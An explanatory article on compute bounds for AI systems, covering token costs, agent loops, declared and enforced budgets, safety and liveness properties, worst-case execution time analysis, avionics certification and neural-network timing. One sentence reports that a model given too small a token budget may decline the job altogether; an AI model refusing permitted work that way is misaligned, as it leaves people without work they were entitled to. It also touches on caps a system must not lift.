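# Compute bounds as a safety property of AI systems

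## What does it mean to limit an AI system's computation?

A compute bound is a limit on how much computation a system may do. It can be expressed in seconds, arithmetic operations, steps, money or, for language models, tokens, the units of text (usually a word or part of one) that the model reads and writes. Engineers have long set these bounds on software that must react in time, such as a car's airbag controller. Language models are a new reason to consider such bounds because their computation now varies so much. The chatbots of 2022 did nearly the same work for each token and usually stopped after a few hundred tokens. A current system may produce tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or act through other software for hours, and the total computation can differ by a factor of 100,000 between requests.

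### Four levels

The smallest unit of computation one can limit is a forward pass, a single run of the input through all of the network's layers. In an ordinary language model, each pass yields one new token, so an answer takes roughly as many passes as it has tokens. A task may take many answers, because an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line) writes an instruction, receives the result and writes again. A broader limit can cover everything that runs at the same time, including copies of the model working on other tasks and any sub-agents that an agent starts to handle parts of its own task.

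The levels multiply:

total operations ≈ operations per pass × passes per answer × answers per task × tasks running at once

Capping one factor in a system's total computation therefore does not cap the total. A model with a fixed amount of computation per pass and a hard cap on each answer can still use any amount of computation if the software around it keeps calling it for more answers. If the total is capped, for example by limiting the number of chips in a data centre, operators can still choose between running more tasks and using more computation on each. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that if each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks at once.

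### What one token costs

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that send every token through the same stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying numbers by the model's parameters, the weights that it acquired in training. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, as an appendix to *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, sets out, and this gives two operations per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts the cost of a forward pass, per token, at about

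C ≈ 2N + 2Lnd

where N is the number of parameters (leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers), L the number of layers, n the number of tokens in the context and d the width of the network. The second term comes from attention, the step that compares the current token with earlier ones and mixes in information from them. Many recent models send each token through only some of their weights, and for those N means the active parameters.

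The formula does not depend on how hard the question is. At equal context length, generating the token that completes "two plus two is" takes as much computation as generating the token that settles a difficult proof.

A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A 500-token answer therefore requires about 10¹⁴ operations, and an agent run of 50 million tokens requires about 10¹⁹.

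These figures ignore attention, which adds little to the short answer but a lot to the long run. Suppose the model has 100 layers and a width of 10,000. For each token it processes, attention then adds 2 million operations per token of context. That is half a percent of the total at 500 tokens of context, but at 100,000 it equals the computation from all the weights. An agent that used contexts of that length throughout would do about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, unless its designers had reduced the attention computation. In small models, attention matters at shorter contexts, so *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes it in its estimates.

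The arithmetic also treats tokens read and tokens written alike, and it assumes that the hardware stores intermediate results for old text instead of reprocessing the whole history at every turn. It leaves out the computation done by the agent's tools. This omission can cause a much larger error than the other simplifications, since a model can start a week-long simulation with a fifty-token command.

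### How the total came to vary

Because a model uses a nearly fixed amount of computation per token, the obvious way to apply more computation to a hard question is to write more tokens. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before its answer. Each token becomes input to the next pass, so the model can build on earlier results. Test-time scaling is the practice of improving performance by using more computation when the model is in use rather than during training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, became more accurate on a mathematics competition in steady proportion to the logarithm of the computation it used, according to the essay *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. Each further gain of the same size therefore required multiplying the computation. The essay puts the cost of a single visual puzzle at about 3,000 dollars for o1's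 successor, o3, at its highest setting.

Models now routinely vary how many tokens they use to reason. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which users pay for but do not see. Some designs also vary the computation per token. A looped model, for example, sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token.

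The agent loop adds the largest factor. A harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends it the task. If the model's output contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when an output contains no tool call. In Anthropic's developer guide *Task budgets*, the sample loop for measuring token use has no counter and repeats until the model's output marks the end of its turn. The length of the run therefore depends on the model's output and on what the tools return. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's hosted agents, gives the example of a coding loop that retries an unreliable test until morning.

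### "Stops within B steps" as a safety property

In computer science, "safety" has a technical sense that fits compute bounds exactly but can easily mislead. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided what one has to prove about a program into two kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, while a liveness property states that something must happen, for example that the program will terminate.

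*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the distinction between safety and liveness properties. It models an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a halted program repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of such sequences.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, whatever it contains, has some continuation that lies in P.

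"Stops within B steps" is a safety property. If the program takes step B + 1, it has violated the property, and nothing it does later can undo that. Lamport (2019) writes in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* that one can point to the place in the run where the violation occurs. "Eventually stops" is a liveness property. Watching a program run for a billion steps does not refute it, because the program might halt at the next step. Henzinger (1992) generalized this in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, where he observed that requiring a response at some time is a classic liveness property, while requiring one within a fixed time has many of the characteristics of safety.

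A proof of safety rests on an invariant, a statement that remains true at every step. A harness can enforce one by counting steps and halting the system when the count reaches B, and building it requires no understanding of the model. A proof of termination needs what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, which typically uses some quantity that falls as the program runs and cannot fall forever. There is no obvious quantity of this kind for an agent that may always find one more thing to check.

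A compute bound can be a safety property without making a system safe in the everyday sense. Under the definition, the "bad thing" can be anything that happens at an identifiable point, so "never prints the letter q" is a safety property. An agent that deletes a company's customer records at step three and halts at step four has respected a bound of 1,000 steps. A harness that halts the system at step B guarantees that it takes no more than B steps, but not that it produces a correct answer by then, which is usually what the user wanted. Stopping the system can also do damage if it leaves a file half-written or a payment half-made.

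### How firmly a limit holds

"A limit of 100,000 tokens" can imply very different things about two systems. Someone may have only declared the number, to the model or in a settings file, or predicted it from earlier runs. A mechanism outside the model may enforce it. Or an engineer may have certified it by giving an argument, which an assessor can check, that the system will stay under the limit for every input it is permitted to receive. Real-time engineers aim for this kind of certification when they establish a program's worst-case execution time.

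Most of the controls that AI companies now put first are declarations. Anthropic's *Effort* describes a setting with five levels, from low to max, for its current Claude models, and calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level the model still reasons about hard problems, but less. Anthropic also warns that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. OpenAI describes its effort setting as one that "guides" the model, which also adapts its reasoning to the task within each level. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests to turn reasoning off. Developers can set the thinking budget to zero on some of Google's older Gemini models, but Google Cloud cautions that the output may still contain text in the style of reasoning.

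Anthropic offers a test version of a task budget for agents on several models. The server inserts a countdown of remaining tokens that the model can read, and the model tends to wrap up as the count falls. The budget is also advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action if interrupting that action would be more disruptive. A declared limit can also change behaviour in unintended ways, since a model given far too small a budget may decline the job altogether.

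Anthropic advises developers to choose a token budget by running a representative sample of tasks without one and starting from the 99th percentile of tokens used. This percentile is a prediction of token use, and it is sensible for planning costs. By definition, one in a hundred of the sampled tasks used more tokens, and the sample gives no information about tasks unlike those in it.

There are also enforced limits. Anthropic's maximum-token parameter caps the length of a single response, including reasoning, and Anthropic states that Claude never generates past it. OpenAI has an equivalent, and notes in its guide that a response can reach the cap before any visible text is written, so the user pays for reasoning but gets no answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. Both caps apply to each response separately, so an agent loop that makes 400 requests can generate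 up to 400 times the cap.

The harness or the hosting service has to enforce any cap on a whole run. The *Budget* setting in Docker's agent software stops a run that exceeds a ceiling on money, tokens or working time, and it can count every agent in the run toward one total. By default, there is no ceiling. Avilla demonstrates a similar dollar cap, which also counts sub-agents, on an Anthropic agent asked to write a market survey. With the cap at 10 cents, the service paused the session at 12 cents, because it checks the total only between requests and lets the request that exceeds the cap finish. The agent had made eleven tool calls and delivered no survey. Avilla then raised the cap to 5 dollars, and the agent finished at 1.83 dollars. The agent could therefore overrun the cap by only one request, while the operator could raise it, as its designers intended. The cap covers only one session,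 so an organisation that starts a thousand sessions needs a further limit on their total.

### Seconds, operations, tokens and money

A limit enforced in one unit does not necessarily limit usage measured in another. Even tokens can be counted in more than one way. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent audits code in three turns. It writes 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of tool output, so its task budget falls by 19,000. The developer's software, which resends the conversation at every turn, transmits about 20,800 tokens of input. Adding that input to the 15,000 tokens the agent writes gives a total of nearly 36,000 for the same run.

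The number of operations per token changes when the context grows, when a different model takes over, or when a looped model varies its depth. The same operations take longer on slower or busier chips, and an agent can spend an hour waiting for a test suite while using almost no model computation. The amount of computation a sum of money buys depends on prices. A smaller model is cheaper per token, as Anthropic reminds users choosing between models, so the same sum buys more tokens from a weaker system. Prices also change. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* puts the fall in running costs at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a fixed spending cap allows ten times as much computation after a year.

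The unit should therefore match the purpose of the limit. A limit meant to enforce a deadline should be set in seconds on known hardware, and a cap in dollars is not a substitute. Perhaps none of the four units is suitable for limiting harm, since a destructive command can be only a few tokens long.

### Four things a bound might secure

People who argue for limits on computation have at least four different benefits in mind, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

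**Timeliness**, the oldest, means that the system delivers its result while the result is still useful. It requires a bound on elapsed time and a usable answer within that bound.

**Visible reasoning** depends on a limit at the lowest level, the single forward pass. If a model can do only so much within one pass, long chains of reasoning have to go through text, which people can read. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* counted this as a gain for oversight, provided developers don't let models reason in an internal form that is not language. This limit applies to the computation between readable tokens, and the number of tokens can be unlimited.

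If more tokens make a model better at hard tasks, then limiting its tokens should prevent it from completing some tasks, including dangerous ones. How much protection this gives depends on how the model's success rate rises with its token budget, and on whether someone can split a task into pieces that each fit within the budget.

**Limited harm** is the most ambitious of the four. A system that goes wrong, or that someone misuses, would run out of computation before it did much harm. This works only if harm grows with the amount of computation, the limit covers every copy and sub-agent, and the system cannot lift the limit.

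## How do real-time engineers establish and certify an execution bound?

Engineers who build brake controllers and flight computers need certified limits on execution time, because a late answer from their software can be as dangerous as a wrong one. They have worked out what an argument for such a limit must contain and where it tends to fail.

### Worst-case execution time

The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a program is the longest it can take on given hardware, for any permitted input and any possible starting state of the processor. Engineers rarely know this number exactly, so they look for an upper bound. *WCET Basics*, a page from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH), defines a good bound as one that is safe, meaning never below the true WCET, and tight, meaning close to it. An unsafe bound can lead to a missed deadline, and a loose one wastes processor time.

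No method can compute the worst-case execution time (WCET) of every program. A method that could would also determine whether any given program ever stops, since a program that runs forever has an infinite WCET. Determining whether a program stops is the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure solves it.

Real-time engineers avoid this problem by restricting the programs they write. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem*, a survey by Wilhelm, Mitra and colleagues (2008), describes the restrictions. Every loop has a maximum number of iterations, and recursion (a function calling itself) is either forbidden or limited to a known depth. Such a program always terminates and has a finite number of paths, but that number can be enormous. A loop that runs 100 times and contains a single two-way branch has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, about 10³⁰, which is too many to time them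 all.

### Static analysis, step by step

Static analysis derives a bound without running the program. Kästner and Ferdinand's *Efficient Verification of Non-Functional Safety Properties by Abstract Interpretation* explains the phases of aiT, a tool sold by their company, AbsInt.

The tool starts from the executable file, because the source code does not show where data will be stored in memory. It reconstructs a control-flow graph from the machine instructions. Each node is a basic block, a sequence of instructions that the processor always enters at the top and leaves at the bottom, and each arrow is a possible jump to another block. The graph contains every path the program can take, and usually some that it can't.

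Value analysis then computes, for each point in the program, a range guaranteed to contain the value in each register (a small storage cell inside the processor). If an index always lies between 0 and 9, the tool can identify the ten memory cells an instruction may read and discard any branch taken only when the index is 12.

These ranges help to establish loop bounds. Wilhelm and colleagues explain how another tool, Bound-T, searches for a loop counter, a variable that changes in the same direction by at least some minimum amount on every iteration. If the tool can also bound the counter's initial and final values, it can calculate the maximum number of iterations. This is in effect a small proof that the loop terminates. When the tool finds no counter, an engineer has to supply the loop bound by hand, and the final result depends on that bound being correct.

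The next phases deal with the hardware. Main memory is much slower than the processor, so the processor keeps copies of some data and instructions in a small, fast memory called a cache. A read from the cache is called a hit, and one that has to go to main memory is called a miss. Processors also overlap the execution of successive instructions in a pipeline. As a result, Wilhelm and colleagues note, the time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on what ran before it. Cache analysis identifies the reads that are certain to be hits on every path leading to them and treats the others as possible misses. Pipeline analysis uses this information to put an upper bound on the time of each basic block.

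Both phases rely on a simplified model of the processor, which must never predict a shorter time than the real chip takes. Manufacturers generally do not disclose enough about their designs for anyone to build and safely validate such a model. Engineers can find errors in the model by comparing its predictions with measurements, but this testing cannot prove that there are none.

### The path calculation

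The last step finds the longest path without listing the paths. In the method known as implicit path enumeration, each block i has a time tᵢ, the bound from the previous phases, and a count xᵢ, the number of times the block runs. A solver looks for the counts that maximise

Σ tᵢ · xᵢ

under constraints that every real run satisfies.

A hypothetical task collects up to ten sensor readings in either a precise or a coarse mode, which stays fixed throughout a run.

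| Block | What it does | Cycles, at most |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set up | 10 |
| B | Test whether to take another reading | 5 |
| C | Take a coarse reading | 20 |
| D | Take a precise reading | 60 |
| E | Store the result (precise mode) | 30 |
| F | Correct and store the result (coarse mode) | 300 |
| G | Return | 5 |

The constraints follow from the graph:

- x_A = 1, because the task starts once.
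- x_B = x_A + x_C + x_D, because the program reaches the test once from the set-up and once after each reading.
- x_B = x_C + x_D + x_E + x_F, because each test leads either to a reading or out of the loop.
- x_G = x_E + x_F, because the program returns after storing its result.
- x_C + x_D ≤ 10, which is the loop bound. Without it the maximum would be infinite.

Given only these constraints, the solver picks ten precise readings followed by the coarse-mode correction:

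10 + 11 × 5 + 10 × 60 + 300 + 5 = 970 cycles

No run can do this, because it would have to change mode halfway. Adding the constraint x_D ≤ 10 · x_E excludes this infeasible path by allowing precise readings only in a run that ends in block E. The longest coarse run now takes 10 + 55 + 200 + 300 + 5 = 570 cycles and the longest precise run takes 10 + 55 + 600 + 30 + 5 = 700, so the bound falls to 700 cycles.

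Suppose that a precise reading takes 60 cycles the first time, when the processor fetches a table from main memory, and 30 cycles after that. If the analysis treats the first iteration separately, a precise run takes at most 430 cycles, so the coarse run becomes the worst case and the bound drops to 570. All three bounds are safe for the same code, and the 400-cycle gap between the first and the last depends entirely on how much the analyst proved.

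These calculations are integer linear programs, and the time needed to solve one can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Wilhelm and colleagues rule out the good approximate solutions that engineers often accept in other fields, because a solution below the true maximum would be an unsafe estimate of the WCET.

### Timing anomalies and the price of pessimism

On many powerful processors, an analysis tool can't safely simplify the hardware analysis by assuming the worst at every uncertain step. These processors have timing anomalies, cases in which a local delay makes the whole task faster. If the tool can't tell whether a read will hit the cache and counts it as a miss, the resulting bound may be too low.

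Wilhelm and colleagues describe a timing anomaly on the Motorola ColdFire 5307, in which a cache hit can lead to a longer total execution time than a miss. The processor predicts which way a branch will go and fetches instructions in advance. After a hit, it may start fetching from the wrong side of the branch, replacing cached instructions that the program needs with ones it doesn't. A miss at the same point delays the processor long enough to prevent this. Considering only the miss would overlook the worst case, so the analysis has to follow both possibilities, and the number of processor states to track grows quickly.

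Overestimating the execution time is also wasteful, even where it is safe. Kästner and Ferdinand put the overestimate at several hundred percent if the analysis assumes that every memory reference misses the cache. With its cache and pipeline models, aiT produced bounds 5 to 10% above the longest measured times for a car application. For an avionics task, Airbus found that the bound was typically about 25% above some measured times. The true WCET lies between the measurement and the bound, so the overestimates are probably smaller than these figures. These are a vendor's examples, though, from older single-core chips that are relatively easy to model.

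A loose bound leaves hardware idle. If a task usually takes 5 milliseconds but has a bound of 25, the schedule must reserve 25 milliseconds for each run.

### Measuring instead

Wilhelm and colleagues reported in 2008 that the common method in most of industry was to run the task on test inputs and measure how long it took. The longest time observed, or high-water mark, can't exceed the worst-case execution time, but engineers usually can't tell how far below it lies. They can add a margin, but the measurements don't show that it is large enough.

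*Low-level memory and timing analysis of flight code for unmanned aerial systems* (Saleab, Sax and colleagues, 2024) describes this limit in the flight software of an electric aircraft. A control task had to finish within a 20-millisecond cycle, and all the times the researchers measured were well below that. But the task took about 1.3 times as long in simulated flight as on an idle system, and 1.6 times as long when they switched the caches off. They concluded that they could not be sure the same margin existed in every flight situation.

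Hybrid methods time small pieces of a program and combine the measurements according to the program's structure. Saleab and colleagues used RapiTime, a tool that adds instructions to record when each block starts and ends. It calculates an estimate using each block's longest observed time and each loop's highest observed number of iterations. The estimate can exceed the time of any complete test run, because it can combine slow block times that never occurred in the same run. It can still be too low. If a loop ran at most eight times in testing but can run ten times, RapiTime's default calculation leaves out two iterations. Saleab and colleagues also collected the data for this estimate on the idle system, and their own comparison of idle and flight conditions suggests that it may be too low for flight.

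Probabilistic methods instead estimate a time that a run will exceed with some small probability, such as one in a billion. An engineer fits a distribution to the longest measured times using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, which hydrologists also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. The estimate may be enough for some systems, but it depends on assumptions about the data. *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) says that these assumptions often fail for execution times, although the theory does help in some cases. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) points out that restricting the analysis to one of the theory's three families of distribution can produce unsafe estimates. The test conditions must also represent the conditions in operation, because curve fitting cannot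 reveal a slow path that the tests never triggered.

These probabilities are also difficult to use in scheduling. *Exploring Busy Period for Worst-Case Deadline Failure Probability Analysis* (2025) states that many key results of classical scheduling theory do not directly apply when execution times are random variables.

### A bound on work is not yet a bound on time

Engineers can sometimes prove a limit on the number of operations a program performs long before they can prove a limit on its running time. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (Takano, 2026) studies the routine that Autoware, a self-driving system, uses to locate a vehicle by matching laser scans to a map. The scanner delivers ten scans a second, so each match must finish within 100 milliseconds. The routine repeatedly adjusts its position estimate until the changes become small,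 and some scans need far more computation than others.

Takano wrote a version that enforces limits of 31 passes over the scan, 2,000 points per scan and 64 neighbouring map cells per point. The routine therefore compares a point with a map cell at most 3,968,000 times, the product of these limits, and Takano constructed an input that reaches this bound. On a set of such stress inputs, the new version took up to 610.5 milliseconds and the original up to 988.2. On the same processor core, the fastest combination of program and input typically took 7.7 milliseconds.

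So the limit on comparisons held, but the routine still took six times as long as before. Part of the time goes to work that the count leaves out. The original version, for example, requests memory from the operating system's allocator about 11 times per point on each pass, and the work bound does not limit how long those requests take. Takano therefore does not claim a certified time bound. The stress inputs are also much harsher than those from normal driving, since no point in 22,416 recorded scans had more than 10 neighbouring cells.

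### Interference between cores

The methods so far assume that the task has the processor to itself. Most current processors have several cores, which run separate software but share memory and the connections to it. When two cores need the same memory at once, one waits. A task that comfortably meets its deadline when running alone may therefore miss it because of a program on another core, even if the two exchange no data.

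Regulators call any hardware or platform feature that allows this an interference channel. Some channels are hard to spot. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, modelled a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap four-core board. Each core has a private cache, but the other cores can still affect it, because everything in a private cache must also be in a larger cache that all four cores share. If one core's activity pushes an item out of the shared cache, the item also disappears from another core's private cache, and that core has to fetch it again.

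The simplest remedies limit what software may do. Ruiz, in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada*, describes a design that fixes each task to one core and never moves it. Tasks that share data across cores take turns in the order in which they asked. With n cores, a task then waits for at most

B = (n − 1) · C_cs

where C_cs is the longest time that any task keeps the shared data to itself. On four cores with a limit of 5 microseconds, that is 15 microseconds. The formula covers only this kind of waiting, and delays in the memory system need an analysis of their own.

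### From one task to a whole schedule

A task that needs 20 milliseconds of processor time can take much longer to finish if more urgent tasks interrupt it. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* (Kaestner, Huembert and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two levels of timing verification: the worst-case execution time (WCET) of the code, and the worst-case response time, measured from when the task is due to start until it finishes.

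For tasks with fixed priorities on one core, engineers calculate the response time Rᵢ of task i from

Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Σⱼ ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ

Here Cᵢ is the WCET bound of task i, and the sum runs over all tasks j with higher priority. Tⱼ is the period of task j, the shortest time between two of its starts, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The rounded term is the number of times task j can start before task i finishes. The equation assumes the worst case, in which all tasks become ready at once. It also assumes that each task must finish before its next start and that no task waits for data held by a lower-priority task.

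Consider three tasks, from highest to lowest priority:

- Control needs 6 milliseconds every 20.
- Telemetry needs 10 milliseconds every 50.
- Logging needs 20 milliseconds every 100.

Because R appears on both sides, engineers start with the logging task's own 20 milliseconds and repeat the calculation until the result stops changing. The first round gives 20 + 1 × 6 + 1 × 10 = 36. Within 36 milliseconds the control task can start twice, so the second round gives 20 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 10 = 42. Within 42 milliseconds it can start three times, so the third round gives 20 + 3 × 6 + 1 × 10 = 48. The fourth round also gives 48, so the logging task finishes within 48 milliseconds, well inside its 100-millisecond limit.

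The result can be sensitive to small errors. If telemetry needs 13 milliseconds instead of 10, the logging task is still unfinished when telemetry starts for the second time, and this extra interruption delays logging long enough for the control task to run once more too. The 3-millisecond underestimate increases logging's response time by 22 milliseconds, from 48 to 70. Schedulers therefore need safe bounds on every task, including those whose own deadlines are easy to meet.

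### Enforcing a bound while the program runs

Proofs can contain mistakes and hardware can fail, so designers also install mechanisms that act during operation. The simplest is a watchdog timer, a hardware countdown that working software must regularly reset. If the software hangs, the count reaches zero and the hardware restarts the processor or switches it to a safe state. Like a harness that counts steps, a watchdog requires no information about how the program works, so it can't detect a program that keeps resetting the timer but does nothing useful.

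An execution budget gives finer control. The operating system counts the processor time a task uses and intervenes when the task exceeds its allowance. *Execution time budget assignment for mixed criticality systems* (2024) describes a scheme that stops a less critical task's job only if the job exceeds its budget, and otherwise guarantees that the job meets its deadline. The budget protects other tasks from an overrun, but the overrunning job does not finish, so engineers must decide in advance what the system does without its result.

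Partitioning applies the same idea to whole applications. In aircraft, the operating system commonly gives each application a fixed time window in a repeating cycle and switches to the next when the window closes. The general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives designers a strong reason to partition applications. Kästner and Ferdinand explain that if functions of different safety levels run together, developers must treat all the software as highest-level unless they can show that the functions are independent in both memory and time. Without a partition, a cabin display would need the same scrutiny as the flight controls running alongside it.

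Partitions can waste much of the processor's time if each window has to fit a very pessimistic bound. Vestal's mixed-criticality model addresses this by giving a task more than one WCET estimate, depending on how much confidence the designer needs. Suppose a flight-control task has an ordinary estimate of 5 milliseconds and a much safer one of 9, and a map display needs 4. Both must run every 10 milliseconds, and the control task goes first. With the safer estimate, the two need 13 milliseconds and do not fit. Vestal's model lets them share the processor as long as the control task finishes within 5 milliseconds. If it runs longer, the scheduler drops the map so the control task can use its full 9 milliseconds.

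The critical task thus keeps its strong guarantee, but the map's guarantee holds only while the ordinary estimates are right. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2017), in *Utilization-Based Scheduling of Flexible Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Tasks*, argue that the usual versions of the model are impractical because, after any critical task overruns, they suspend every less critical task and assume that all the other critical tasks will overrun too. Their version makes that assumption only about the task that overran. *Dynamic Budget Management with Service Guarantees for Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2020) instead gives the critical tasks a common budget, so the scheduler can distribute time according to what each job needs.

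The schedulers used in practice have stayed simpler than those in this research. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) examined programs that let several operating systems share a processor. These hypervisors separate applications of different criticality using fixed core assignments, repeating time windows, fixed priorities and a form of execution budget. Engineers set these up before the system starts, which makes them easier to check than a scheduler that changes its behaviour after an overrun.

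### What certifiers require

Developers of airborne software must satisfy a regulator, and they usually do so by following DO-178C, an industry standard that sorts software into levels from A (most critical) to E. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance with US airworthiness rules. An applicant who follows it should meet every objective for the software's level and produce the records that demonstrate this.

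Timing is a small part of DO-178C. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* places worst-case execution time (WCET) under the objective that the code be accurate and consistent, along with memory use and the absence of runtime errors. Rapita Systems, the maker of RapiTime, notes that DO-178C also calls for developers to consider how compiler options, linker options and hardware features affect the WCET. The developer's final summary must include the timing margins.

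The standard does not require the kind of proof that static analysis provides. According to Rapita Systems, engineers widely use a combination of manual analysis and measurement, and certification authorities currently accept it. Rapita sells an automated alternative, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the standing of the manual method. An aircraft can therefore carry approved software whose timing evidence rests partly on tests and engineering judgement. Certification means that an assessor has accepted the argument for the timing bound, and the strength of such arguments varies.

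Aviation regulators have added detailed guidance for processors with several cores. Europe's regulator, EASA, published *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the US regulator, the FAA, followed with the nearly identical AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). Both apply when at least two cores are active and the processor or any of the software is at level A, B or C. Neither is mandatory, but an applicant who chooses another method must still show compliance with the underlying rules.

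The guidance asks the applicant to do the following:

- Identify the exact processor, the number of active cores and all the software components that the platform will host.
- Fix and document the settings that affect timing, such as core speeds and the allocation of shared memory.
- Find the interference channels and verify that the chosen countermeasures work.
- Verify that the software's combined demands never exceed what the hardware can supply, using worst-case scenarios.
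- Verify that every component works correctly and has enough time when everything runs together in the final configuration.
- Provide ways to detect failures inside the processor and contain their effects. These may include a "safety net" outside the processor.

At level C, applicants need not verify the combined demands or the handling of failures. They can also skip the interference analysis if the safety assessment does not require strict partitioning, but they must then test all the software together.

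How an applicant establishes the WCET depends on the platform. Under robust time partitioning, no application can use more than its allotted time on a core, whatever the other cores are doing. An applicant who has verified this, along with similar protection for memory and other resources, may determine each application's WCET separately. The same applies to a component for which the applicant has shown that interference in time is under control. Otherwise, both regulators call for the WCET to be determined "by analysis and confirmed by test" on the actual processor with all the software running. They prefer real hardware to simulation because manufacturers keep the relevant mechanisms secret, which makes a simulation less likely to reveal errors.

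Both documents also assume that each application stays on the core assigned to it at start-up. They cover systems that move tasks between cores during operation only if the applicant can show that strict limits keep the behaviour predictable, for instance by restricting the system to configurations that have already passed the checks.

The resulting approval applies only to particular software on a particular processor with particular settings, and it can even depend on the measuring equipment. Saleab and colleagues recommend flying with the timing instructions still in the program, because removing them produces different code from the code that was analysed. If engineers change a compiler option or activate another core, they may have to redo part of the work.

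Even within those limits, a WCET bound addresses only the timing part of regulators' objective for multicore software, which is that all components "function correctly and have sufficient time to complete their execution". Developers have to show separately that the components function correctly, through reviews, tests and sometimes formal proofs.

Sometimes the mechanism that keeps a program within its bound causes a poor answer. If Takano's scan matcher finds more than 64 map cells near a point, it uses the first 64 and ignores the rest. This limits its work, but the result may be wrong, so the routine marks it as unreliable and the vehicle has to estimate its position in other ways.

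## Can the running time of a neural network be bounded?

Engineers can use static analysis to certify a bound for a small network on suitable hardware. Many programs are hard to analyse because the number of times their loops repeat depends on the input. In an ordinary neural network, the design determines how many multiplications and additions a run takes, so engineers know every loop bound in advance.

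### A fixed network on a predictable processor

In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) bounded the running time of the controller for an F1/10 car, a model racing car that steers by laser scanner. The controller must issue a command every 100 milliseconds, during which the car travels 24 centimetres at top speed. Every missed deadline introduces an error, and enough of these errors can cause a crash.

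Common software for running networks prevents this kind of analysis. TensorFlow Lite, a popular choice for small devices, needs a full operating system and manages memory in the background while the network runs. So Pearce and colleagues wrote Keras2C, a tool that turns a trained network into plain C code with fixed loops that runs only that network. They compiled the code for Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis, and used an existing timing tool to derive a worst-case execution time of 82.83 milliseconds. The steering command is therefore always on time, provided the timing tool's model of the processor is right.

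The guarantee holds only with fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of digits after the point. With floating-point arithmetic, where the point can move, the tool returned a bound of 3,235 milliseconds. Pearce and colleagues consider that figure inaccurate, because it is hard to predict how long floating-point operations take, but without a more accurate bound they could not guarantee that the deadline would be met.

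They also timed a million runs on a Raspberry Pi. TensorFlow Lite averaged 0.096 milliseconds, ten times faster than the generated code, which averaged 0.98. But TensorFlow Lite's slowest run took 2.27 milliseconds, 24 times its average, while the generated code's slowest run took 1.40.

This controller is tiny, with only 24,320 connections, each with one weight. The bound works out to about 170 processor cycles per connection on a 50-megahertz chip. At that rate, a language model with 100 billion active parameters would need up to four days per token.

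*Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker, 2024) presents a design for faster hardware that engineers could still analyse. The processor has 16 cores, each of which can apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The cores have small local memories instead of caches, and a separate core copies data in and out of them on a fixed timetable. The compiler can work out this timetable in advance because the network has no branches that depend on the input. Only one transfer runs at a time, so the cores cannot delay each other. Kirschner and colleagues intended the processor for image networks such as ResNet50, which has about 25 million weights, but they published the design before they had any timing results.

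Even when a network's running time is fixed, the step after it may take a variable amount of time. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes around the objects in an image, and a procedure called non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that the computation this procedure needs grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. To bound the running time of the whole detector, an engineer also has to cap the number of boxes, much as Takano capped the number of map cells that the scan matcher compares.

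### Graphics processors and shared servers

Large networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips, whose designers optimise for average speed. As Kirschner and colleagues point out, these chips often share memory with the main processor, which causes the same sort of interference that occurs between the cores of a flight computer.

Users of a commercial language model also share its chips. The server first processes a request's prompt and then generates the answer one token at a time. To keep the hardware busy, it advances many requests together, producing one token for every active request at each step. It also fits pieces of newly arrived prompts into these steps. Too much prompt text in one step makes that step take longer and delays the next token for every active request in the batch.

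*VelServe* (Datta, Khare and colleagues, 2026) measured how often steps exceed a limit of 150 milliseconds. Servers already cap the number of tokens processed in a step, but this limits the work, not the time. The existing scheduler Medha predicts how long each step will take and adds work until the predicted time reaches the limit. It planned no steps over the limit, but between 1.4 and 4% ran late, either because the prediction was too low or because the host computer stalled.

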